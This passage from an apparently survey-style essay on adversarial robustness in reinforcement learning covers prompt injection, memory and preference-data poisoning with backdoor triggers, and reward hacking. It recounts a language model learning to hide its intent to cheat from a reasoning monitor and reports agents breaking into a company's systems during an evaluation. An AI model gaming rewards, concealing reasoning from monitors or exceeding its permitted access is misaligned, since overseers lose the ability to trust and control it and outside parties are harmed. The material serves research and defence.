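Detection can still be useful despite this argument, because it limits an attacker to observations consistent with how the environment behaves. If a robot moves one metre to the left, an illusory attack has to show it a position that such a move could have produced. Many pixel attacks fail this condition because they create images the game would never display. An independent sensor would restrict the attacker further, unless the attacker controlled that too.

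### What the new benchmarks measure

Researchers have often tested defences on their own tasks with their own versions of the attacks, which makes the results hard to compare. Robust Gymnasium, which Gu and others published in 2025, offers more than 60 tasks in robotics, safe reinforcement learning and multi-agent learning. Testers can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment itself, at random or with an adversary. Gu and others tested standard and robust algorithms and found significant weaknesses in both.

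In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) focus on defences that filter observations before a trained policy uses them. They trained agents on a lunar lander and a motorway driving task, using DQN (a deep Q-network), PPO and SAC (which learns both a policy and action values). They attacked each agent with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten smaller steps, and with JSMA, which changes only the most influential numbers in the observation. The full comparison, with three random seeds and five attack budgets, took 115,200 episodes.

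The table shows some of the results. Each score is an agent's average return over budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the same agent's return with no attack and no defence.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Moving average | Added noise | Coarser values | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
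| Motorway, DQN, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Motorway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Several defences did more damage than the attacks. The detector replaced suspicious observations with the last one it considered clean, which left the lander acting on outdated information. With the detector, the lander's DQN agent scored close to −2.02 under all three attacks, so the detector itself probably caused the failure.

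In experiments by Mohan and colleagues, smoothing the last three observations with a moving average helped the lander's SAC agent considerably. But it nearly halved the return of the motorway's SAC agent, an agent the attacks had barely affected. These results don't support their claim that the moving average consistently performs well.

High scores can also be misleading. The lander's PPO agent scored up to 1.47 under attack without a defence, but Mohan and colleagues explain that it played so badly to begin with that small changes sometimes helped it. The motorway's PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and defence. The simplest explanation is that its actions hardly depend on its observations, like those of an agent that always goes left, so altering the observations has little effect.

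Averaging over budgets can also hide a collapse. An agent whose return is normal at every budget up to 0.025 but falls to zero at 0.05 would still score 0.75. The lander's DQN agent scored 0.79 under FGSM, which on its own is consistent with either gradual degradation or sudden failure.

The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. PGD did less damage than FGSM to the lander's DQN agent, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and others described. Each of PGD's ten steps was a tenth of the budget, so it could use the full budget only if every step went in the same direction. The software gives the attacks the agent's policy but not the defence, so they aren't adaptive. A defence that scores well might still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

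These benchmarks make some fair comparisons possible. With RoAd-RL, a developer can test different filters on the same trained agent, with the same attacks and budgets, and measure how much each filter reduces the agent's performance when there is no attack. Robust Gymnasium lets developers compare training algorithms under different kinds of disturbance. CROP compares training methods by their certificates, so its rankings don't depend on the strength of an attack, though they depend on how tight each method's certificates are. RoAd-RL doesn't yet include adversarial training or certified defences, which Mohan and colleagues plan to add, so developers can't use it to test whether its filters work better than training with the penalty or against a learned attacker.

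## Whether the framework fits reinforcement learning for language models

The agents in these benchmarks control landers, cars and robots, and most of their observations are lists of numbers. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to write better answers and to act as agents that search the web, run code and operate software. An MDP can describe this training, but many of the attacks and defences covered so far rely on properties that text lacks.

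### From prompts and tools to states and actions

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model on single answers with training it as an agent that acts over many steps. The table adapts this comparison. The "context" is all the text the model receives as input at a given step.

| Part of the MDP | Training on single answers | Training an agent |
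|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The relevant part of the world, such as files, accounts and web pages |
| Observation | The prompt | The context |
| Action | One complete answer | Text, or a call to a tool |
| Transition | The run ends | Tools, websites and users respond |
| Reward | One score from a preference model or an automatic checker | A score for finishing the task, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress |

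Training a language model on single answers hardly requires an MDP, because each run ends after one action. The value of that action is its reward, and an attacker has no later steps to plan for. The results about timing and long-term damage matter only for agents, which take several actions in a run.

An agent usually faces a partially observable problem. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure game. The agent types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, but never sees the full map.

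Papers differ on what counts as the state and what counts as an observation. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats the model's input as an observation of a larger state, while *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the sequence of past observations and actions is the whole state. If an attacker plants a false sentence on a web page that the agent reads, this changes an observation under the first definition, but it changes the state under the second because the sentence becomes part of that sequence.

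The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cautions that the MDP applies mainly to agents trained or fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Many agents are general-purpose models with a set of instructions, and nobody calculates a reward while they work. A defender can still analyse such an agent as an MDP, but must first decide what counts as its return.

### Where the fit is poor

In most of the experiments on observations, the attacker could change each number by up to ε. Text has no natural measure of distance that would limit an attacker in the same way. The number of changed characters is easy to count but is a poor measure of change in meaning, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction and a faithful paraphrase may change almost every character. Measuring differences in meaning requires another model, which an attacker can also try to fool.

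If the state includes the whole history, it grows at every step, so the agent never returns to the same state within a run. This makes a table of action values useless. False observations also last longer. A memoryless robot that misreads one camera image gets a new image at the next step, whereas a language model rereads a planted sentence at every step as long as it stays in the context.

*Agent Lightning* treats each complete output of the language model as one action, which makes the action set enormous. Outputs are made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs of just 20 tokens. Treating each token as an action would reduce the choice to 100,000 per step, but it would make runs much longer and leave the number of possible contexts just as large. McMahan and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithms are impractical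 either way.

A defender can simplify the problem by monitoring only tool calls, since a program can check which files an agent is about to delete. Zhang, Geng and colleagues give this approach some support by assuming that ordinary text doesn't change the environment. That assumption is too strong, because a message can persuade a user or another agent to do something harmful.

### Poisoned feedback and flawed checkers

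In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a preference model r to predict these choices, typically using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The language model learns to write answers that score highly under the reward function r. An attacker can change the rewards by supplying false comparisons, without access to the preference model.

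*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) states the attacker's problem in much the same way as Rakhsha and colleagues did for rewards. The attacker has a target policy π† and looks for the smallest set of false comparisons D that achieves it:

minimise |D| subject to ‖π† − π(D₀ ∪ D)‖₁² ≤ ε

Here D₀ is the set of existing comparisons, and π(D₀ ∪ D) is the policy trained on both sets. The paper proves that a solution exists for any deterministic target policy.

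Experiments suggest that D can be small. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and others in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons planted a backdoor in models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). It also cites Wu and others, who manipulated models by flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels.

Such a small share can be enough because the attacker can concentrate it in comparisons that contain the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a rare trigger word to 500 of the 100,000 comparisons in a dataset and falsifies their labels. The attacker then controls only 0.5 per cent of the data, but that includes every comparison with the trigger.

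The training method also affects how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. Pathmanathan and others found that backdoors needed at least 4 per cent poisoned data under PPO with a preference model. One likely reason is that the poisoned data has to corrupt the preference model first, and the language model then has to produce the behaviour that the preference model wrongly rewards.

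Other attacks have subtler effects. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, which made a model write unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word. It also reports that in PoisonBench, a benchmark, the effect of poisoning was log-linear in the share of poisoned data. If that means the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 1 to 2 per cent increases the effect as much as going from 2 to 4 per cent, and removing half of the poisoned data helps less than a defender might hope. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that larger models are not inherently more resistant to poisoning and often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly.

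Automatic checkers don't need human labels, but they also make mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models used to check whether an answer matches a reference solution. These models often accepted answers with no content, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:".

Training with a flawed reward can still raise a model's test score. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points, but rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 and random rewards by 21.4. Other families of models gained little or nothing from the false rewards. The training probably brought out abilities that the Qwen model already had. A rising score on one model is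 therefore weak evidence that the checker used to reward it works.

### Instructions hidden in observations

A prompt injection can hide in anything that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *RAISED* (2026) models it as an attack on a tool's output. If the tool returns the text o, the attacker picks a position k and a string adv, and the agent receives

first k characters of o + adv + the rest of o

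This model limits where the attacker can write but not how different the text can be. The original output remains intact, so an agent that could always tell which part was planted would lose nothing, and robustness need not reduce its ordinary performance. But if the attacker can replace a true price with a false one, the agent may be unable to recover the truth, as in the example with L and R.

*RAISED* distinguishes an agent's success at its task without an attack, its success under attack, and the attacker's success rate. A low attacker success rate is not enough to show that an agent works well under attack, because an agent that stops working whenever it reads something suspicious would also have a low rate.

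*Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) adds a controller that maintains a validated version of the context. The attacker can alter what the controller observes but can't directly overwrite the validated version. This roughly restores the SA-MDP's separation between the true state and the observation, which an ordinary context lacks. The protection depends on how well the controller validates new content, since harmless-looking fragments may pass one at a time and gradually change the context.

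### Poisoned long-term memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this in two steps. At the end of session t, the system updates its memory M using the record τ of that session. At the start of the next session, it retrieves the entries c that seem relevant to the user's new request x:

M(t) = U(M(t − 1), τ(t))

c(t + 1) = ρ(M(t), x(t + 1))

U and ρ stand for whatever methods the system uses to write and retrieve memories. An attacker who alters one tool result changes τ, which may add a false entry to M. That entry can affect every later session that retrieves it.

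Memory poisoning starts as an attack on an observation and becomes a change to the state when the agent saves the result. Despite its name, it doesn't change the model's weights. Like a backdoor, it may have no visible effect until a particular request triggers it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes an attack in which a document, web page or code repository makes an assistant store a false memory about its user. That memory can then resurface in several later conversations.

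Attackers may not need to plant a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only queries to the agent. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the reported success rates were over 95 per cent for storing false entries and over 70 per cent for the full attack, but the test conditions were idealised.

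Agents can appear to work normally while their memories are poisoned. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. With clean memories, they were 91 to 97 per cent accurate, but poisoned memories shifted 55 to 67 per cent of their responses towards the attacker's target. False entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users.

Storing a false entry in an agent's memory is easier than making the agent act on it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), attacks stored their entries 98 per cent of the time on average and changed the agents' behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), about 99 per cent of false entries got into memory, but almost none affected the agent's answers when it retrieved only three memories per request. Correct examples already in memory kept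 its answers correct. The attacks worked better when the agent retrieved ten memories.

The agents in *When Agents Remember Too Much* also started with clean memories from a five-day working week, but these protected them much less. Correct memories probably help most when they show the agent how to handle the same kind of request, and designers can't count on having such examples for every task.

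These success rates give little information about how an attack develops. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack runs on agents with memory. According to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report, the study appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*. It covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The Regina researcher explains in an article republished by Stuff that backdoor and slow-drift attacks could escape checks on individual steps until late in a run. Some attacks also made the agent's behaviour look more worrying, then less worrying, before taking effect.

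The results for slow drift are more informative than those for backdoors, because they show that a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to failure. The study concludes that testers should evaluate whole runs. Because the attacks were simulated, the study can't show how common they are in practice.

Some attempts are already happening. Microsoft (2026) found companies using links with pre-written prompts to influence which sources AI assistants remember and recommend. But attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely, according to O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*

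Memory can also cause harm without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents increasing amounts of ordinary history and then asked them the same test questions. Safety violations became more common as the history grew, more because of the amount stored than its order. A broader search of memory was more likely to retrieve something that didn't suit the current request.

### When the agent reaches its own reward

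The threat models so far assume that the attacker and the victim are different, so they leave out the possibility that the agent interferes with its own reward. In reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It may exploit a mistake in the checker or tamper with the checker directly.

Suppose the robot gains a fourth action, which jams its reward meter so that the meter records 3 at every step. Always jamming the meter has a recorded value of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, compared with 14.22 for always going fast. With Q-learning, the robot would learn to jam the meter, although it would then do no work for the factory.

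Jamming the meter is the best policy for the rewards as recorded. The fault is that those rewards differ from the factory's goals, not that anyone has corrupted this MDP. A language model agent can face the same situation if it can edit files on the computer that runs its tests.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a language model on programming tasks, with automatic tests supplying the reward. The model learned to pass the tests without solving the tasks. A second model that could read the first model's written reasoning caught 95 per cent of such cases, while one that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60 per cent.

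They then compared this training with a version that also penalised the model when the monitor found signs of cheating in the model's reasoning. After enough training with the penalty, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention to cheat. The penalty had made the monitor part of the reward, so the model learned to avoid being flagged by the monitor as well as to pass the tests.

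Reward hacking can also be a problem after an agent has stopped learning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

The defences against reward poisoning offer little help here. Banihashem and colleagues' method assumes that an outsider made the smallest change to the rewards that would promote a target policy, an assumption that doesn't fit an agent looking for the highest score. The corruption-robust algorithms tolerate only a limited total amount of corruption, but an agent that has found a way to cheat can use it in every episode.

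### Which defences carry over

Developers have tried several of the defences for MDPs on language models. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) apply the SA-MDP to conversations. They want a lower bound on the probability that a conversation stays safe for k turns when an attacker can make small edits to each user message. If every turn is safe with probability at least p, the simplest bound is pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound falls to 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20.

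They propose the bound βᵏ, where β is a lower bound on the probability that a turn leaves the conversation safe and not much closer to becoming unsafe. They say βᵏ improves on pᵏ when β is greater than p. But under their definitions, β can't be greater than the best available p, because every turn that meets the stricter condition is also safe.

The experiments covered six language models, with edits of about five characters. The rate at which the models stayed safe exceeded the guaranteed rate by 0.19 to 0.30. However, the method estimates its probabilities from 100 samples for each group of similar conversations. If all 100 are safe, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true probability of staying safe on each turn is above 0.97, which guarantees a probability of only 0.55 over 20 turns.

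The certificates also don't cover the attacks that matter most. Crescendo, for example, gradually steers a conversation towards harmful content through the meaning of its messages, and isn't limited to changing a few characters. Liu and colleagues found in tests that the models stayed above the certified level under this attack, but acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Adversarial training has a more direct counterpart, since developers can train a model on examples of injected instructions. *RAISED* uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) defines a policy as uniformly robust if no allowed perturbation brings its return more than ε below its average return under perturbation. The paper says this standard may be too restrictive and also defines a weaker, probabilistic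 one. The weaker standard suits accidental changes, but an attacker will look for the exceptions it permits.

Adaptive attacks have been as damaging to defences for language models as they were to those for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Some of the defences trained the model to resist such attacks. The team adapted their attacks to each defence, partly with reinforcement learning, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero.

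Voting also applies to language models. RobustRAG (Xiang and others, 2024) gets a separate answer from each retrieved document and combines the answers, which limits the influence of a few false documents. Like voting over messages between agents, it works badly when the answer depends on combining information from several documents.

The amount of computation required is a problem for detectors of memory poisoning. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour. The obvious method is to remove one memory at a time and rerun the agent, but with ten memories this takes ten extra runs per request.

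There is no established equivalent of robust planning over uncertain transitions for agents that use the web, because nobody can write down a useful set of all the things websites and users might do. There is also no established way to certify the total return of an agent that uses tools. Liu and colleagues certify only that a conversation stays safe, which a model could achieve by refusing every request.

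## Whether reliability depends on withstanding attacks

Many systems that use reinforcement learning have no obvious enemy. The developer of a warehouse robot might still ask whether research on attacks would make the robot more reliable. Lei and colleagues claim that attacks and defences are key elements of reliable algorithms, but don't explain why. The argument below is a reconstruction of what could support their claim, not something they wrote:

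1. A reliable system performs acceptably in the conditions it meets in use, not only on average in training.
2. Departures from the training conditions reach the agent through some part of the MDP.
3. A worst-case bound over a set of changes covers every change in the set, whether malicious or accidental.
4. Testing average performance gives no such bound.
5. Reliability therefore requires an understanding of attacks and defences.

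Their suggestions for future work fit this reading. Under the heading of robustness, they recommend studying faulty sensors and poor connections, both of which can occur without an attacker.

### Training runs that fail by themselves

The first step follows from the definition of reliability. But an agent can also be unreliable under the same conditions it was trained in, because training can go wrong.

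Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the random seed. They divided the agents into two groups of five, and a t-test found a significant difference between the groups' learning curves (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The difference was due to chance, but a researcher who had used a new method for one group could have mistaken it for an improvement. There are 126 ways to divide ten agents into two groups of five, so this single split doesn't show how often such differences occur.

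Seemingly minor settings can matter even more. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged the two hidden layers of PPO's policy network from 64 units each to 400 and 300, the average return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. Three implementations of TRPO with the same network averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when they multiplied every reward by less than 0.01, although scaling the rewards this way doesn't change which policy is best.

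In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured variation across 100 runs of each algorithm on each task. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30 per cent of PPO runs failed. The table compares four algorithms on simulated control tasks scored from 0 to 1,000. The spread is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores, as a share of that range.

| Algorithm | Average spread, whole run | Average spread, last 100,000 steps | Tasks with a 95th percentile below 200 |
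|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 33% | 26 of 48 |
| SAC | 20% | 25% | 24 of 48 |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 11% | 17 of 48 |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% | 17% | 19 of 48 |

The average spreads cover only the 21 tasks on which all four algorithms had a 95th percentile of at least 200. TD-MPC, which plans using a learned model of the environment, varied least. Its spread was still more than twice the largest in Tanaka and Mahmood's supervised learning experiments, 5 per cent, which they use as a rough standard.

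Common statistics can hide such failures. Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so a graph's band of one standard deviation either side of the mean would run from 193 to 927 and exclude every failed run. The standard error is only 37, and it would shrink further with more runs even if the same share of them failed.

Chan and colleagues measure both spread and risk. Their measure of spread is the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Their measure of risk is the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst results:

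CVaR(α) = average of X, given that X is in its lowest share α

If only 20 of the 100 runs scored 0, both percentiles would be 800, so the interquartile range would be zero and would not show the failures. The average score of the worst tenth would also be zero, which would show them. Chan and colleagues apply both measures across training runs, across repeated runs of a finished policy, and over time within a training run, where they look at sudden drops and at the fall from the best performance so far. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines some of these measures with others designed for epidemic control, and the best-ranked algorithm was the same with or without them.

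Results vary less between seeds in some kinds of reinforcement learning. In *DAGent* (2026), which trained language models to do research on the web, the standard deviation across three seeds was below 1.6 percentage points on all three benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), on learning to reach goals from recorded data, describes its variation between seeds as small, though whether it is depends on the application. The average variance in success rate was 0.0025 to 0.0043, depending on the environment, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points.

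A developer can often deal with bad training runs by training several agents and keeping the best. The chosen agent's score may be partly due to luck in testing, so it needs a second test. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), noise in the evaluation accounted for 16 per cent of the variance between seeds for agents with memory and 37 per cent for those without. The rest reflected real differences between the agents. Selection works less well if the agent keeps learning while in use, which is why Tanaka and Mahmood consider variation between runs a safety concern.

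Developers have to check how much results vary between training runs. *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026) found that 38 of the 66 papers it reviewed did not discuss multiple training runs or variance. Results also vary between runs in research on attacks, which is why Li and colleagues reported medians.

### Rewards that are wrong from the start

The second step of the argument works well for a dirty camera or a slippery floor, but not for a reward that never matched the designers' goals. Suppose a breakdown costs the factory 20 because it stops a production line, but the robot's designers entered a repair cost of 5. The robot learns to go fast, with a recorded value of 14.22. Its true value to the factory is

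(2 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 20) / 0.109 = 1.83

while going slow would be worth 10. Nobody has altered the MDP that the designers wrote down. A certificate showing that the recorded value stays above 12 under attack would be correct, but it would be no help to the factory. An agent that tampers with its own reward, like the robot that jams its meter, causes a similar problem.

One could defend the argument by treating the designers' mistake as a corruption of the MDP they should have written, but methods for planning under uncertainty would then help only if the designers realised that the repair cost was uncertain. If they knew only that a repair cost between 5 and 20, the robust choice would be to go slow, which would guarantee 10, while going fast would guarantee only 1.83. They are more likely to learn that the cost is uncertain from the factory's accounts than from research on attacks.

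### Whether the bound covers real accidents

A worst-case bound applies to accidents as well as attacks. If no change in a set can reduce the robot's value below 10, no accident in that set can either.

Training against attacks can also help with accidental changes of the same kind. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trained policies on recorded data, then continued training while an attacker altered their actions. On Hopper, the resulting policy scored 89.3 under random changes to its actions. On Ant, a policy trained this way scored 91.6 under attack, while one trained only on recorded data scored −21.0.

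The bound doesn't apply to anything outside the set. Most experiments on observations let each number change only slightly. A broken sensor that always reads zero can far exceed that limit, and a delayed observation can exceed it if the robot has moved since the reading. The usual defences therefore give no guarantee against the faults that Lei and colleagues mention. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of research on images, where lighting, weather and camera defects can cause much larger changes. Designers can enlarge the set, but this often worsens ordinary performance.

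### Robust agents under natural changes

Training against small perturbations might even make an agent worse at handling other changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested this on Atari games by comparing ordinary deep Q-learning agents with agents trained using RADIAL or the penalty on policy changes that Zhang and colleagues introduced with the SA-MDP. The study altered the screen in simple ways that don't depend on the agent's policy, such as blurring or rotating it. Shifting the screen by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but it can turn a pixel at the edge of a white ball from white to black, which is the largest change possible for a pixel.

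The effect of each alteration is

impact = (normal score − altered score) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means the change did no harm, and 1 means the agent's performance collapsed completely. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Change | Bank Heist: penalty / RADIAL / ordinary | Pong: penalty / RADIAL / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
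| Compression artefacts | 0.96 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.00 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

These results don't show that robust training made agents worse. Nearly every agent's performance collapsed under nearly every change, so there could be little difference between robustly trained agents and ordinary ones. The largest difference favours robust training. Blurring ruined the ordinary Bank Heist agent's performance but hardly affected the agent trained with the penalty.

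Korkmaz's better evidence comes from varying the strength of the changes. Over a range of brightness settings, the robustly trained agents collapsed while the ordinary agent was almost unaffected. Korkmaz proposes that adversarial perturbations mainly alter fine detail, so training against them leaves an agent more vulnerable to changes in broad features such as brightness. For example, an agent that learned to ignore the edges of a door because an attacker could blur them might rely on the door's overall brightness instead, and then fail when somebody turned off a light. Korkmaz's measurements of how each change affects fine and coarse detail in the images are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show what the networks rely on.

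A follow-up study, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), looked for the changes to a screen that most affect an agent's choice of action. It found that agents trained with the penalty were sensitive to different changes than ordinary agents were, and that their sensitivity varied more over time. This suggests that robust training can move a weakness instead of removing it. The same author wrote both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

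Other experiments found that training against attacks also helped agents handle other kinds of change. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) reports that training against altered actions made simulated robots more robust in environments that differed from the training one. Tessler and colleagues' agents, also trained against altered actions, mostly handled changes in a robot's mass better than ordinary agents did. These results are consistent with Korkmaz's, because altering an action can have much the same effect as making a robot heavier, whereas small changes to pixels have little in common with a change in lighting. Training against attacks can still fail even against a new attack of a familiar kind, as it did when KataGo repeatedly lost to rings of stones.

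### Random noise and other cheap tests

The fourth step is true, since a system that performs well on average can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. But a developer who worries only about accidents may not need a worst-case bound. If a robot completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, and the tests represent the conditions of use, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about one run in 1,000, which may be reliable enough for a warehouse.

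Tests that take little computation, such as adding random noise, can also find some of the same faults as attacks. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, compared designed attacks with random noise of the same size on Cartpole, Space Invaders and Pong. They trained a model to imitate each agent, using 500 of its games, and the model predicted the agent's actions with about 90 per cent accuracy on average. On Cartpole, attacks based on this model changed the agent's actions more often than noise did, but in all three games they reduced its reward by only about as much as noise.

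The attacks may have been weak. The model was trained only on situations that the agent normally got into, so its predictions probably became less accurate once an attack had pushed the agent into unusual ones. The agents were also so fragile that a better attack could have done little more damage. In Pong, a total change of 0.8, or about 0.01 per pixel if spread evenly over the screen, was enough to make the agent fail.

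Stronger attacks give a very different result. The table shows the average returns of ordinary PPO agents in tests by Li and colleagues, who set the same size limit for the noise and the attacks.

| Task | No change | Random noise | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |

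Noise reduced the Walker2d agent's return by less than 1 per cent, while the worst attack reduced it by 93 per cent. Passing a noise test is therefore poor evidence that an agent can withstand an attack. The test is still useful, because it takes very little effort and a failure reveals a serious weakness. The same applies to teams of agents. The Light Blue Touchpaper post describes experiments in which one team member acting at random did considerable damage, and one trained to cause harm did more.

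Testing an agent with simple changes to the image also takes little computation. In Korkmaz's 2023 experiments on the game James Bond, shifting the image by one pixel had an impact of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for an attack designed to change the agent's actions. That attack looked for the smallest change that would alter an action, so one designed to lower the score as much as possible might have done more damage. The strengths of the simple changes differed between games, so a tester may have to try several.

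### Necessary, sufficient or useful

Research on attacks is not enough to make reinforcement learning reliable. A developer with a perfect defence would still have to choose the right reward, discard bad training runs and work out what conditions the system will operate in.

Whether a system must withstand attacks to be reliable depends on who else can affect it. A trading program has rivals who profit from its mistakes, so it has to withstand them to perform acceptably. Test runs without an attacker don't show how often it will fail, because a rival can deliberately create a situation that would otherwise be rare. A robot in a closed factory could be reliable even if nobody had ever studied attacks. Its designers might still need a worst-case bound for rare but disastrous accidents, but they could get one without research on attacks. For example, operations researchers developed robust MDPs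 to deal with errors in estimated probabilities, not attackers.

The evidence best supports the weaker claim that research on attacks is useful. An attack can find failures that random noise misses, and some of these could also happen by accident. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but a badly calibrated sensor errs in the same direction every time, which can do far more harm. A developer who finds a damaging attack can check whether a plausible fault would have a similar effect. If it would, fixing the weakness makes the system more reliable even if nobody attacks it. If no plausible fault would, and the system has no likely attackers, the developer may do better to spend the time improving the reward or making tests more realistic.

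## Which problems the surveys leave open, and how far each has moved

*The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) listed eight open challenges in the security of deep reinforcement learning, which few researchers had studied at the time. Lei et al. and Wu et al. later made their own lists. The table compares the three lists, with an assessment of how far each problem had moved by 2026. "Solved in a special case" means that an answer exists under assumptions that exclude most practical systems.

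| Problem | Behzadan and Munir, 2018 | Lei and colleagues, 2023 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal theory, convergence and regret | Yes | Yes | – | Solved in a special case |
| How the parts of the MDP depend on each other | – | Yes | – | Solved in a special case |
| Attacks on several parts at once | – | Yes | – | Partly answered |
| Attackers with partial knowledge | – | Yes | – | Partly answered |
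| Attacks on the true state and on motors | Yes | – | – | Partly answered: models and some defences exist |
| Sensor faults and late information | – | Yes | – | Partly answered |
| Privacy and stolen policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly answered |
| Secure rewards | Yes | – | – | Partly answered for outside tampering, less so for reward hacking |
| Secure exploration and recovery from attacks | Yes | – | – | Partly answered |
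| Attacks that the defender has not seen | – | – | Yes | Partly answered |
| Computing cost | – | – | Yes | Partly answered |
| Scale | – | – | Yes | Partly answered |
| Common metrics | Yes | – | Yes | Partly answered |
| Explanation | – | – | Yes | Largely untouched |
| Hardware | – | – | Yes | Largely untouched |
| Off-switches that attackers can't misuse | Yes | – | – | Largely untouched |

Only privacy appears in all three surveys. Theory and metrics each appear in two, although Behzadan and Munir raise metrics outside their list of eight. The table leaves out their suggestion to look for parallels between misbehaving agents and psychological disorders such as addiction, because it is more a source of ideas than a problem to solve.

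### How the parts depend on each other

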